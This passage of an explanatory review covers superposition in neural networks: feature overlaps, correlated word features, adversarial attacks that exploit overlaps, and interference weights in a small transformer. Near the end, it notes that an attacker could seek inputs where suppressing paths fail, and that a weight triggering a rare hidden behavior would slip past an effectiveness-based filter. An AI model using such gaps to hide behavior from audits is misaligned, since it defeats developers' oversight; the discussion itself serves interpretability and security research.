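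Training can also leave much larger overlaps in place. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) of networks with at least as many dimensions as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Random initial weights sometimes pulled several features toward the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favors sparse activations then kept them there.

A linear readout does not need orthogonal features, as the example of French and legal text showed. If there are no more features than dimensions and no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others, the readout can avoid all crosstalk by using a suitable reading direction for each feature.

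With 28 features per dimension, a readout can't be orthogonal to every other feature, but it can be orthogonal to a chosen few with only slightly more crosstalk from the rest. In a random dictionary, a reading direction for French that is orthogonal to 100 chosen features has to be about 2 percent longer, which raises the crosstalk from all the others by about 2 percent. Avoiding 1,152 features, half as many as there are dimensions, would raise it by 41 percent. A network could use this to prevent crosstalk from features that often appear alongside the one being read.

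Garg and colleagues take this freedom to an extreme by starting with nearly orthogonal directions, then adding one large vector to every feature direction and a different large vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every reading direction. All the feature directions now point almost the same way, and so do all the reading directions. A researcher who looked only at the angles between feature directions would expect severe crosstalk, but each readout still picks up almost nothing from the other features. Setting one feature to zero, or projecting out its direction, would hardly affect how these readouts measure the rest.

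The construction requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all feature and reading directions have lengths close to one and the errors are small, each feature's direction must nearly coincide with its reading direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. Long reading directions amplify any noise in the activation vector, so there is probably some pressure against them in a real network.

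### Whether the angles depend on a choice of measure

All these figures measure angles with the ordinary dot product, a choice that *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) questions. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the dot product of its final activation vector with a vector for that word. If we transform the word vectors with any invertible matrix and apply the matching inverse transformation to the activation vectors, these dot products stay the same. The model's predictions therefore stay the same too, but the angles between features can change. Since the training objective depends only on the predictions, it does not single out one set of angles as correct.

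A suitable stretch can move the French and legal-text directions from 80 degrees apart to exactly 90, but it doesn't change the crosstalk in the readout. Before the stretch, a later layer that reads French along the French direction picks up 0.17 from a legal text. After the stretch, the layer's reading direction is transformed to compensate and no longer matches the French direction, so the layer still picks up 0.17.

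*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a change of this kind generally alters cosines and lengths. Linear readouts stay the same if their directions change along with the activations, and so do the feature values that a sparse autoencoder calculates. The rank of a set of vectors, which is the number of dimensions they span, also stays the same.

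The floor on total overlap holds for every inner product (a way of measuring length and angle, such as the dot product), because changing the inner product doesn't change the rank of the Gram matrix. If we rescale the directions to length one under the new inner product, their Gram matrix still has ones on its diagonal and at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and the derivation uses only these two facts. Changing the inner product can shift overlap from some pairs to others, but it can't make 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions all orthogonal to each other.

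Park and colleagues propose measuring overlap with a "causal inner product", chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are orthogonal. They estimate it from the spread of a model's word vectors. With this inner product, most pairs among 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal, and the larger overlaps were mainly between related concepts.

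The near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the measure captures meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that, under the same transformation, made-up categories of unrelated words such as "toaster" and "penguin" also look orthogonal, as do concept directions from untrained, random word vectors. Even joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, are nearly orthogonal. The transformation spreads vectors apart as evenly as possible, and most pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are close to a right angle anyway. To be convincing, the overlaps would have to be clearly smaller than the 1/√m that random directions produce.

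Ordinary angles between features may also be meaningful. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), gradient descent, the usual training method, can favor solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective does not require this.

The freedom to change the measure also depends on the part of the network being studied. Park and colleagues analyze the final activation vectors and the word vectors, while the Gemma dictionary describes the residual stream after layer 13 of 26. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, any invertible change to the query or key vectors leaves the model's output the same if the other set is changed to match. That change has no effect on the residual stream. Gemma's layers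 also rescale the activation vector to a standard size before using it, so an arbitrary stretch of the residual stream would generally change what they receive. Angles in the residual stream are facts about the particular trained model, but Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether they recur across training runs before drawing wider conclusions from them.

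## How the data decide which features overlap

The features in the pentagon and in the calculations for Gemma were independent, so crosstalk between them only added error. In real text, features often occur together. A passage that mentions Christmas often mentions December too, so "December" is evidence for "Christmas", and a network can reduce its error by letting the two directions overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues call this constructive interference and study it in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

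### Storing ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network as in the pentagon example, but on text from Wikipedia, with words as the features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common ones, and formed about 1.8 million passages of 20 lines or paragraphs each. The input for each passage is a list of 10,000 values, with a 1 for each word that occurs in the passage and a 0 for every other word. The network compresses this list to a smaller set of numbers, such as 200 or 1,000, and is trained to rebuild the list from them. As in the toy model, the researchers know exactly what the features are, but here the correlations between features come from real text.

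When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1. In real passages, related words such as "December" and "day" add to this output through their overlaps with "Christmas" and usually bring it closer to 1. This crosstalk improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contain "Christmas". For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network recovers almost nothing from the word alone but explains more than half of the variance in real passages.

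A negative bias keeps the network from outputting "Christmas" for every passage about December. It also lowers the output for "Christmas" when the word appears in an unusual context, without related words to offset the bias.

### When crosstalk is proportional to the signal

The simplest case is two features that always have the same value, stored in one dimension. Both directions point the same way and have a length of 1/√2, so h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The readout of feature 1 is f₁/2 + f₂/2, where the second term is crosstalk. Because f₁ = f₂, the readout equals f₁ exactly, without a ReLU or a bias.

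The same thing can happen with many features. Their covariance matrix, as Prieto and colleagues define it, holds the average product of each pair of feature values. Its rank is the number of separate patterns needed to build up every input, which is one for the pair above. Suppose there are d features and m dimensions, and the rank is at most m. The best network without a ReLU then makes WᵀW a projection onto those patterns. Since every input already consists of them, the projection leaves it unchanged, and for each feature

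‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ = fᵢ

The sum is the crosstalk, so

crosstalk on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

Crosstalk is therefore proportional to the signal. The feature's own direction has a length less than one, so it recovers only part of the signal, and crosstalk supplies exactly the rest. If the feature is absent, the contributions from all the other features cancel.

The squared lengths of the directions in this solution add up to m, so an average feature supplies only a fraction m/d of its own readout. A network that instead filters out crosstalk as noise with a ReLU needs directions of length about one, whose squared lengths add up to about d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and about 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favors the constructive solution. A narrow layer favors it too, probably because so many features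 per dimension would produce too much crosstalk to filter, while a few shared patterns still capture much of the variation.

Real text has only approximately low rank. Patterns beyond the m strongest cause errors, which the ReLU and bias can partly remove, so a network can use correlations and filtering together. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that the 522 most frequent words passed a threshold of 0.5 on their accuracy score without a ReLU in the readout. Another 4,073 words passed only with the ReLU. Correlations help with many of these words, but filtering is still needed.

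### Circles, clusters and opposite pairs

In Wikipedia text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. In a network that represents 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the 12 months reproduce this pattern. Plotted along the two dimensions in which they vary most, they form a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. No two months have orthogonal directions, but a linear readout still explains 98 percent of the months' variance. If all 10,000 words were uncorrelated and equally variable, the best linear readout would explain 10 percent on average. Part of the difference arises because the months are frequent words, and frequent words get a larger share of the space.

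Other words cluster by meaning. With 200 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found groups such as verbs, proper names and sports, and a group of science words with separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared lengths. Even words that the network reconstructs poorly lie in sensible clusters, so a meaningful position does not show that a network stores a feature accurately.

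In a smaller experiment, the arrangement of features depended on the number of dimensions. Each artificial input had a hidden time of year, and each of 12 features was more likely to be present the closer its own time of year was to the input's. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a network without a ReLU does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs like those in the toy model. Six dimensions are just enough to hold six such pairs at right angles to each other. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction and the overlap disappeared.

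The data were the same at every width, so correlations alone do not determine the overlaps. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that features which often occur together may end up aligned or well separated, depending on the training objective and the feature distribution.

Vectors can also form a circle because of how a network calculates. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. No two numbers were correlated in its data, but their vectors still formed circles because the network calculates with the sines and cosines of angles. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94 percent when the researchers kept only the dimensions that hold these values, and to 3 percent when they removed only those dimensions. The circles of months and weekdays in language models could come from correlations, from calculations of this kind, or from both.

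### What deleting a correlated feature takes away

In the pentagon, setting feature 1 to zero lowered the readout of feature 2 from 1.309 to its correct value of 1. With correlated features, the same operation can make a correct readout wrong. For example, if two features share one dimension and always have the same value, setting one to zero halves the readout of the other.

Suppose a network represents the 12 months as features on a circle in two dimensions, and their values, measured from their averages, follow the time of year. In December, the December feature has a value of 1, November and January have 0.87, and so on down to −1 for June. Across the year, these values have rank two, so two dimensions are enough for exact readouts. December supplies a sixth of its own readout, while November and January supply an eighth each. Setting December's value to zero lowers its readout from 1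 to 0.83, but setting both neighbors to zero lowers it to 0.75.

Projecting out December's direction does more damage, because it removes the whole difference between winter and summer. When December is active, the readouts of all 12 months fall to zero. When January is active, its own readout falls from 1 to 0.25. When March is active, no readout changes.

These results were derived mathematically for an idealized network, and Prieto and colleagues did not delete single features from their trained networks. Their closest test compares a word alone with the same word in context, which removes all the other words at once. Based on that test, deleting "December" would probably weaken the output for "Christmas", but the size of the effect is unknown because several other words also contribute. If so, this dependence is part of how the network stores "Christmas", and a researcher who treated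 it as noise would misread the effect of deleting "December".

The overlap between two features might also survive retraining after the direct link between them is removed from the data. Word embeddings give each word a vector based on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the vectors for the months form a circle if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) recovers the circle from the co-occurrence counts of the 12 months alone, based on 17 million words of Wikipedia.

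Karkada and colleagues took a table of co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words and removed all the co-occurrences between different months. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but a set of number words was not. Breaking the link between December and January would probably require removing seasonal information from much of the vocabulary. However, the experiment removed counts from a simple word model and did not retrain a language model without a feature.

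### How attacks use the overlaps

Overlaps that help on ordinary inputs can do harm on unusual ones. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, although the right answer stays the same. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable to such changes as superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how much superposition explains this vulnerability in practice. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) traces how correlations in the data lead to overlaps, and how those overlaps lead to successful attacks.

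Their main experiments use an artificial task. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and then calculates a score for each class. To move the answer from class j to class k, the most efficient attack of a given total size changes each input i in proportion to

vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction along which the network writes that input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which it reads the two classes.

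Suppose classes 1 and 2 are orthogonal and the attack aims to turn 1 into 2. If class 3 lies halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is instead 45 degrees from class 1 and 135 degrees from class 2, the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 for every 1 it takes from class 1 and adds to class 2. Class 3 then changes the most, although it is neither the original answer nor the target. Attacks found by a standard search method matched the formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

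Correlations in the data made these attacks more likely to transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and an attack designed for one network worked on another only 5 percent of the time. When the classes tended to occur together in pairs, 33 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes followed a cycle like the months, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

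When the data contained pairs of classes that occur together, the network placed the classes in each pair at right angles, whereas such features overlap in the word network. The tasks probably explain the difference. A network that rebuilds a list of words can use "December" as evidence for "Christmas", but a network that has to determine which of two classes has more evidence needs to represent them without overlap.

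Stevinson and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under attack, on the artificial task. They varied the number of classes per dimension, counting each class as one feature.

| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
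| With 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain most of the decline. Robust accuracy is 11.1 percent with eight classes in two dimensions, compared with 87.2 percent with ten classes in five dimensions.

In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks that moved the answer between two other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts when the overlap is zero. The test shows that attacks work through the overlaps, but it doesn't show that the orthogonal class is safe from attack.

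### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 in two dimensions but only 0.16 in ten. The overlaps were similar across training runs and partly reflected which classes look alike, such as cats and dogs.

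A network without a narrow layer can behave the same way if weight decay is strong. Raising the weight decay reduced the number of dimensions one classifier effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, which favors helpful overlap in the word network, therefore also makes overlap a better guide to attacks on an image classifier.

Widening the layer in the image classifiers from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Robust accuracy was low at every width, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks do not succeed merely because a narrow network has less capacity. The figures also suggest that overlap between the final class directions is not the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable. Overlaps in earlier layers may matter more, or the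 cause may be something else. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

### Why robust training reduces superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) applied adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, to toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The training made the models more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training. Models that stored features in opposite pairs were unusually robust for their number of features, so robustness depends on how features are arranged as well as how many are stored.

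*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) studies this question in toy models of the same size. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values of up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values of up to 0.2. At four levels of sparsity, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training drops the features that an attack can easily corrupt, which leaves more room for the rest.

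The experiment's design made this result likely. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 for these data, which is about five times the largest possible value of a weak feature. Storing a feature that an attack can overwhelm has little benefit. But Elimadi also found that adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training when all 100 were equally strong, so the effect does not depend entirely on weak features.

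The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of the network. They take this as a sign of less superposition, although an SAE's error also depends on how well a sum of single directions describes the activations. Strong attacks increased the number of active SAE features in the last part of the network from 126 to 351. One would expect this increase if attacks work through many small overlaps, but SAEs may also behave differently on attacked images because those images are unlike the training data.

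Nobody has yet directly reduced superposition in a large network to see whether the network becomes more robust. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Bereska and colleagues (2025) in which adversarial training increased the estimated number of features when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, but reduced it when the task was harder or the network was smaller. Dropping features may therefore be how a network becomes robust when capacity is limited, rather than a general effect of adversarial training.

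## Unwanted connections in a small language model's weights

To understand how a network works, researchers need to know how features in one layer produce later features and outputs, even if they already know every feature direction exactly. A natural approach is to calculate the strength of the direct connection between each pair of features, called a virtual weight. But features that share dimensions also share weights, which creates some connections that serve no purpose in the network.

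### Why weights overlap too

Suppose an earlier layer writes feature j along the direction wⱼ, a grid of weights M transforms the activation vector, and a later layer reads feature i along the direction rᵢ. The virtual weight from j to i is

Vᵢⱼ = rᵢ · (M wⱼ)

The virtual weight from feature j to feature i is the amount by which the readout of feature i rises when feature j rises by 1. It is called "virtual" because the network stores M and the directions but not V.

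In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Chris Olah explained why superposition of features forces the weights between them into superposition as well. To connect "French" to a later feature, "an accented letter comes next", with strength 1, a network adds a pattern to M that responds to the first direction and writes along the second. This also connects every other pair of features, with a strength equal to the overlap at one end times the overlap at the other. If "legal text" is 80 degrees from "French", the network also gains a connection of 0.17 (the cosine of 80 degrees) from legal text to accented letters. If "a clause number comes next" is 80 degrees from the accent feature, the network also gains a connection of 0.03 from legal text to clause numbers.

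These side effects can add up when a layer holds many intended connections. Olah notes that some may be useful. In a network that needs to connect legal text to clause numbers, a side effect supplies a small part of that connection. Side effects that are useless or harmful are called interference weights.

### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the toy model that produced the pentagon, this time with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2 percent of the time. It treats the network as 100 circuits, each of which copies one input to the matching output. The virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of WᵀW. The 100 diagonal entries do the copying, and the other 9,900 connect unrelated features.

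Here it is obvious which connections the task requires. In a language model it isn't, so Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference:

- **Distance from an ideal.** Each virtual weight has an ideal value, roughly the one it would take if training could adjust every virtual weight separately. Interference is the difference between the actual value and the ideal.
- **Effect on the loss.** The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. A virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference.

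The two definitions give different results when a network leaves out a useful connection because it would cause too much crosstalk elsewhere. By the first definition, the connection has a real weight, which an equally large negative interference weight cancels. By the second, its weight is zero and there is no interference.

The second definition also considers each weight in isolation. If every weight in a group contains a little signal and more noise, removing any one may help even though removing all of them hurts. Olah and colleagues found a related problem in a toy model with two groups of features that never occur together. On average, features had positive weights to their own group and negative weights to the other. Removing this pattern raised the loss, but the pattern was useful only because it reduced the effect of the interference weights.

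Training the network twice gives another way to tell real weights from interference weights. Olah and colleagues trained a second network with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the data samples, and compared each virtual weight across the two. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while an interference weight in one did not predict the same weight in the other. After longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a similar pattern in two one-layer language models.

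Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence in a network trained on correlated features. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on classes that followed a cycle, separate runs learned nearly the same arrangement, so the runs' unwanted connections would probably agree too. Olah and colleagues had to look for settings in which two runs settled on different arrangements.

They needed such settings for a harder toy model, which they built because real and interference weights overlap in size in language models. The toy model has 128 features in 16 dimensions and learns a random set of about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections. Some of its interference weights are also as large as real ones, so ignoring small weights is not enough.

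### Expanding a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, 2.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens.

The input and output tokens already have clear meanings, so only the layer's 1,024 neurons needed a dictionary. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 features, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then multiplied the model's matrices together along each path to get every virtual weight. The input side has 5,120 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary and one for each of 1,024 positions in the text.

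| Virtual weights | Millions |
|---|---|
| From inputs directly to output tokens | 20.97 |
| From inputs directly to transcoder features | 20.97 |
| From transcoder features to output tokens | 16.78 |
| From inputs to output tokens, through four attention heads | 83.89 |
| From inputs to transcoder features, through four attention heads | 83.89 |
| Between pairs of inputs, setting how much one attends to the other | 104.86 |

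The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error added back, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

The 16.8 million direct weights from one token to another can't all be set independently, because they come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million entries. Changing one entry in an input token's vector generally changes that token's weights to all 4,096 output tokens.

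### From "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes some paper titles in capital letters, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". The score for each possible next token, called its logit, is the sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention to earlier tokens, and one through the neurons.

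"E" ranks first overall because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three paths, though none of them scores it highest. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely", and the neurons "ATION", which would form ACETYLCHOLINATION, not a real technical term.

The direct path's largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the model's predictions worse whenever it affects them. The weight does little harm because other paths reduce the score of "utions" enough to keep its probability low.

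Training could have removed this connection if it could have adjusted each virtual weight separately, so Turner and colleagues attribute it to weight superposition. They believe it is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. It is an especially clean example because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a faulty dictionary cannot have produced it.

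The loss function helps explain why such a weight can survive. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Slightly raising a wrong token's score increases the loss at a rate equal to that token's probability. Once other paths have made "utions" improbable, training does almost nothing to correct the weight.

### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

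Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify interference weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

The formula for effectiveness is

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a is the amount the weight adds to each token's score, p is the model's probability for each token, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of a when each token counts in proportion to its probability. E is the average over the text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions with and without the weight.

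For a weight w that leads directly to one output token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the strength of the source. For the direct weights from "IN", s is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its source is rare or if its target is improbable whenever the source is present.

For the same kind of weight, helpfulness is

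helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw·1(j is the next token)]

The final factor is 1 when j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Removing a positive weight lowers the score of token j. This makes all the other tokens more probable, which reduces the loss through the first term, but the removal also adds sw to the loss whenever j is correct.

In a hypothetical example, two weights from "IN" both have a value of 1. The first leads to a token that the model gives a probability of 0.3 and that is correct 30 percent of the time. The second leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001 that is never correct. Averaged over occurrences of "IN", their scores in nats are:

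| Target token | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.3, correct 30% of the time | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| Probability 0.0001, never correct | 0.00005 | −0.00006 |

The weights are equally large, but the first is about 2,000 times as effective. In the trained model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible continuations in capitals.

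In the example, the first weight's effectiveness and helpfulness are similar because the model's probability for the token is right. If the model's probabilities were exactly right in every context, removing any weight could only raise the loss, by an amount equal to the KL divergence, so a weight can be harmful only where the model's predictions are wrong.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) takes a similar approach to the overlaps between features. Its measure of effective interference combines the angle between two features with how often and how strongly they are active together. Two features that never occur together therefore have zero effective interference, even if their overlap is large.

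### Why size is an unreliable guide

Sometimes the largest virtual weights are the ones that matter. For example, one transcoder feature in the small model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list of top weights.

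Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down the list. Some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones, because a weight can change the predictions noticeably and make them worse.

A third feature responds strongly only to line breaks, mostly in blocks of code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but attention supplies almost exactly the opposite position signal, so position has little net effect. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The most effective weights are the negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention provides a signal when the surrounding text looks like code, and these negative weights block it on spaces and tabs but not on line breaks.

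This feature shows a limit of looking at virtual weights one at a time. Its position weights are real, but each can be understood only together with another path that cancels it.

The same problem appears in larger models. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), the input tokens most strongly connected to one feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have nothing to do with what the feature does. On the prompt "The team completed all", the feature's largest input comes from the token "all", followed closely by a feature two layers earlier.

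That second result comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Olah and colleagues say Anthropic adopted these graphs largely to avoid interference weights. A feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing, however large its virtual weights are. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights whose two features were never active together across millions of tokens. But each graph explains only one prompt. A complete description of the model would have to cover every context, so researchers would again have to decide which weights to ignore.

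### How many connections the small model needs

Turner and colleagues calculated the effectiveness of every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens of text. They then removed the weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random. The last column of the table shows each rise in loss as a drop in the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

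| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Drop in probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 6.8% |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level than removing the least effective ones first. But even when weights were chosen by effectiveness, performance was much worse with only 1 percent of the virtual weights left, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

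Measuring a weight's helpfulness takes a lot of computation, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6 percent of the weights were helpful, 12.7 percent had no effect, and about 40 percent were harmful. In total, the helpful weights lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. In a separate sample that covered the extremes better, the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

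Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 percent of the weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent account for 99 percent. These estimates assume that the effects of individual weights add up, which may not be true when many are removed together. But 2.43 percent of the 331 million weights is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

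About 95 percent of the virtual weights in this model had a nonzero effect on its predictions, so it is close to literally true that everything in the model depends on everything else. Many of these dependencies matter little in practice, since removing almost half of the weights hardly changes the loss. But millions of small connections are useful, so the model is not just a few clean circuits surrounded by noise.

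These results may not show what happens when someone removes a feature, for two reasons. Turner and colleagues removed connections, or virtual weights, from the expanded model, and deleting a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters, whereas deleting a feature removes thousands of its connections at once. The model also has only one layer, and in the hand-built network from *Circuits in superposition 2* the largest errors first appeared in the second layer.

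### Whether better units would need fewer connections

Turner and colleagues suspect that the model looks so dense because they described it in the wrong basis. The same calculation can require many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose each of 100 word endings makes each of 100 word beginnings more likely by the same amount. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights. Describing it with one feature for "end of a word" and another for "start of a word" takes 201: 100 into the first feature, one between the two features, and 100 out of the second.

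This explanation is plausible but untested. Several of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and the attention heads probably mix several functions, so the basis could be improved. But real pairs of tokens differ in how often they occur together, and a model that captures those differences may need many separate weights in any basis. Turner and colleagues propose judging a basis by whether the vast majority of its weights are ineffective or harmful and the few that remain are easy to interpret.

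One candidate method, described in Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*, splits up the model's parameters instead of its activations. It looks for simple parts of the weights whose interactions explain the model's output. Turner and colleagues expect these parts to have interference weights of their own, because the parts still communicate through the residual stream. Other researchers train networks to have few weights from the start, or use single neurons as the units of analysis.

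Alternatively, the basis may be good enough and the ranking at fault. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for every component of a network. At each step, the method picks a random number of components to keep, removes mostly those with the lowest scores, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Unlike the helpfulness measure, it accounts for how the removals interact.

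The learned ranking was tested on a version of the toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues had proposed finding the real weights with measures that take little compute, such as a weight's size, its average contribution when the target feature is active, and how often both features are active together. The learned ranking did much better than all of these, and removing the interference weights it identified lowered the network's loss.

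The result shows that interference weights can together do measurable harm and that a learned ranking can find them. It doesn't settle the question for language models, because the toy model was designed with about 200 intended connections, which guarantees that a sparse description exists. Turner and colleagues doubt that any ranking would do much better than theirs on the small transformer, because so many of the transformer's weights are helpful.

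### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights

If interference weights are only noise, anyone studying what a model has learned to do could leave them out. Olah and colleagues think this is likely to be true for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Training did not produce these weights for a purpose, so they are unlikely to be part of a plan or a goal. But the researchers are not fully convinced and say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They suggest that whether models can be described completely may depend on it.

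The case for ignoring interference weights is weaker when security matters. They may be one cause of adversarial examples, and the attacks that Stevinson and colleagues studied exploit overlaps that do little harm on ordinary inputs. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is nearly harmless only because other paths usually suppress "utions", so an attacker could look for an input on which those paths don't suppress it.

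Averages can also hide rare but intended behavior. Suppose a weight changed the predictions by 0.05 nats on one of the 537 million tokens that Turner and colleagues used, and had no effect on the others. Its average effectiveness would be about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, below the cutoff of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for removing 70 percent of the weights. If that token triggered a hidden behavior, the filter would remove the weight along with the noise.

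## What else changes when one feature is pushed in a language model

In the one-layer transformer, researchers could remove connections one at a time. In larger models, they more often push a whole feature and see what else changes. This technique, called steering, adds the feature's direction to the activation vector while the model runs. People use it, for example, to make a model refuse more requests or stay on a topic. Other features may change along with the intended one.

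### Counting changes in later features

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether a feature's properties predict the side effects of pushing it. Duan took 300 sparse autoencoder features from each of four language models, all small by current standards: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

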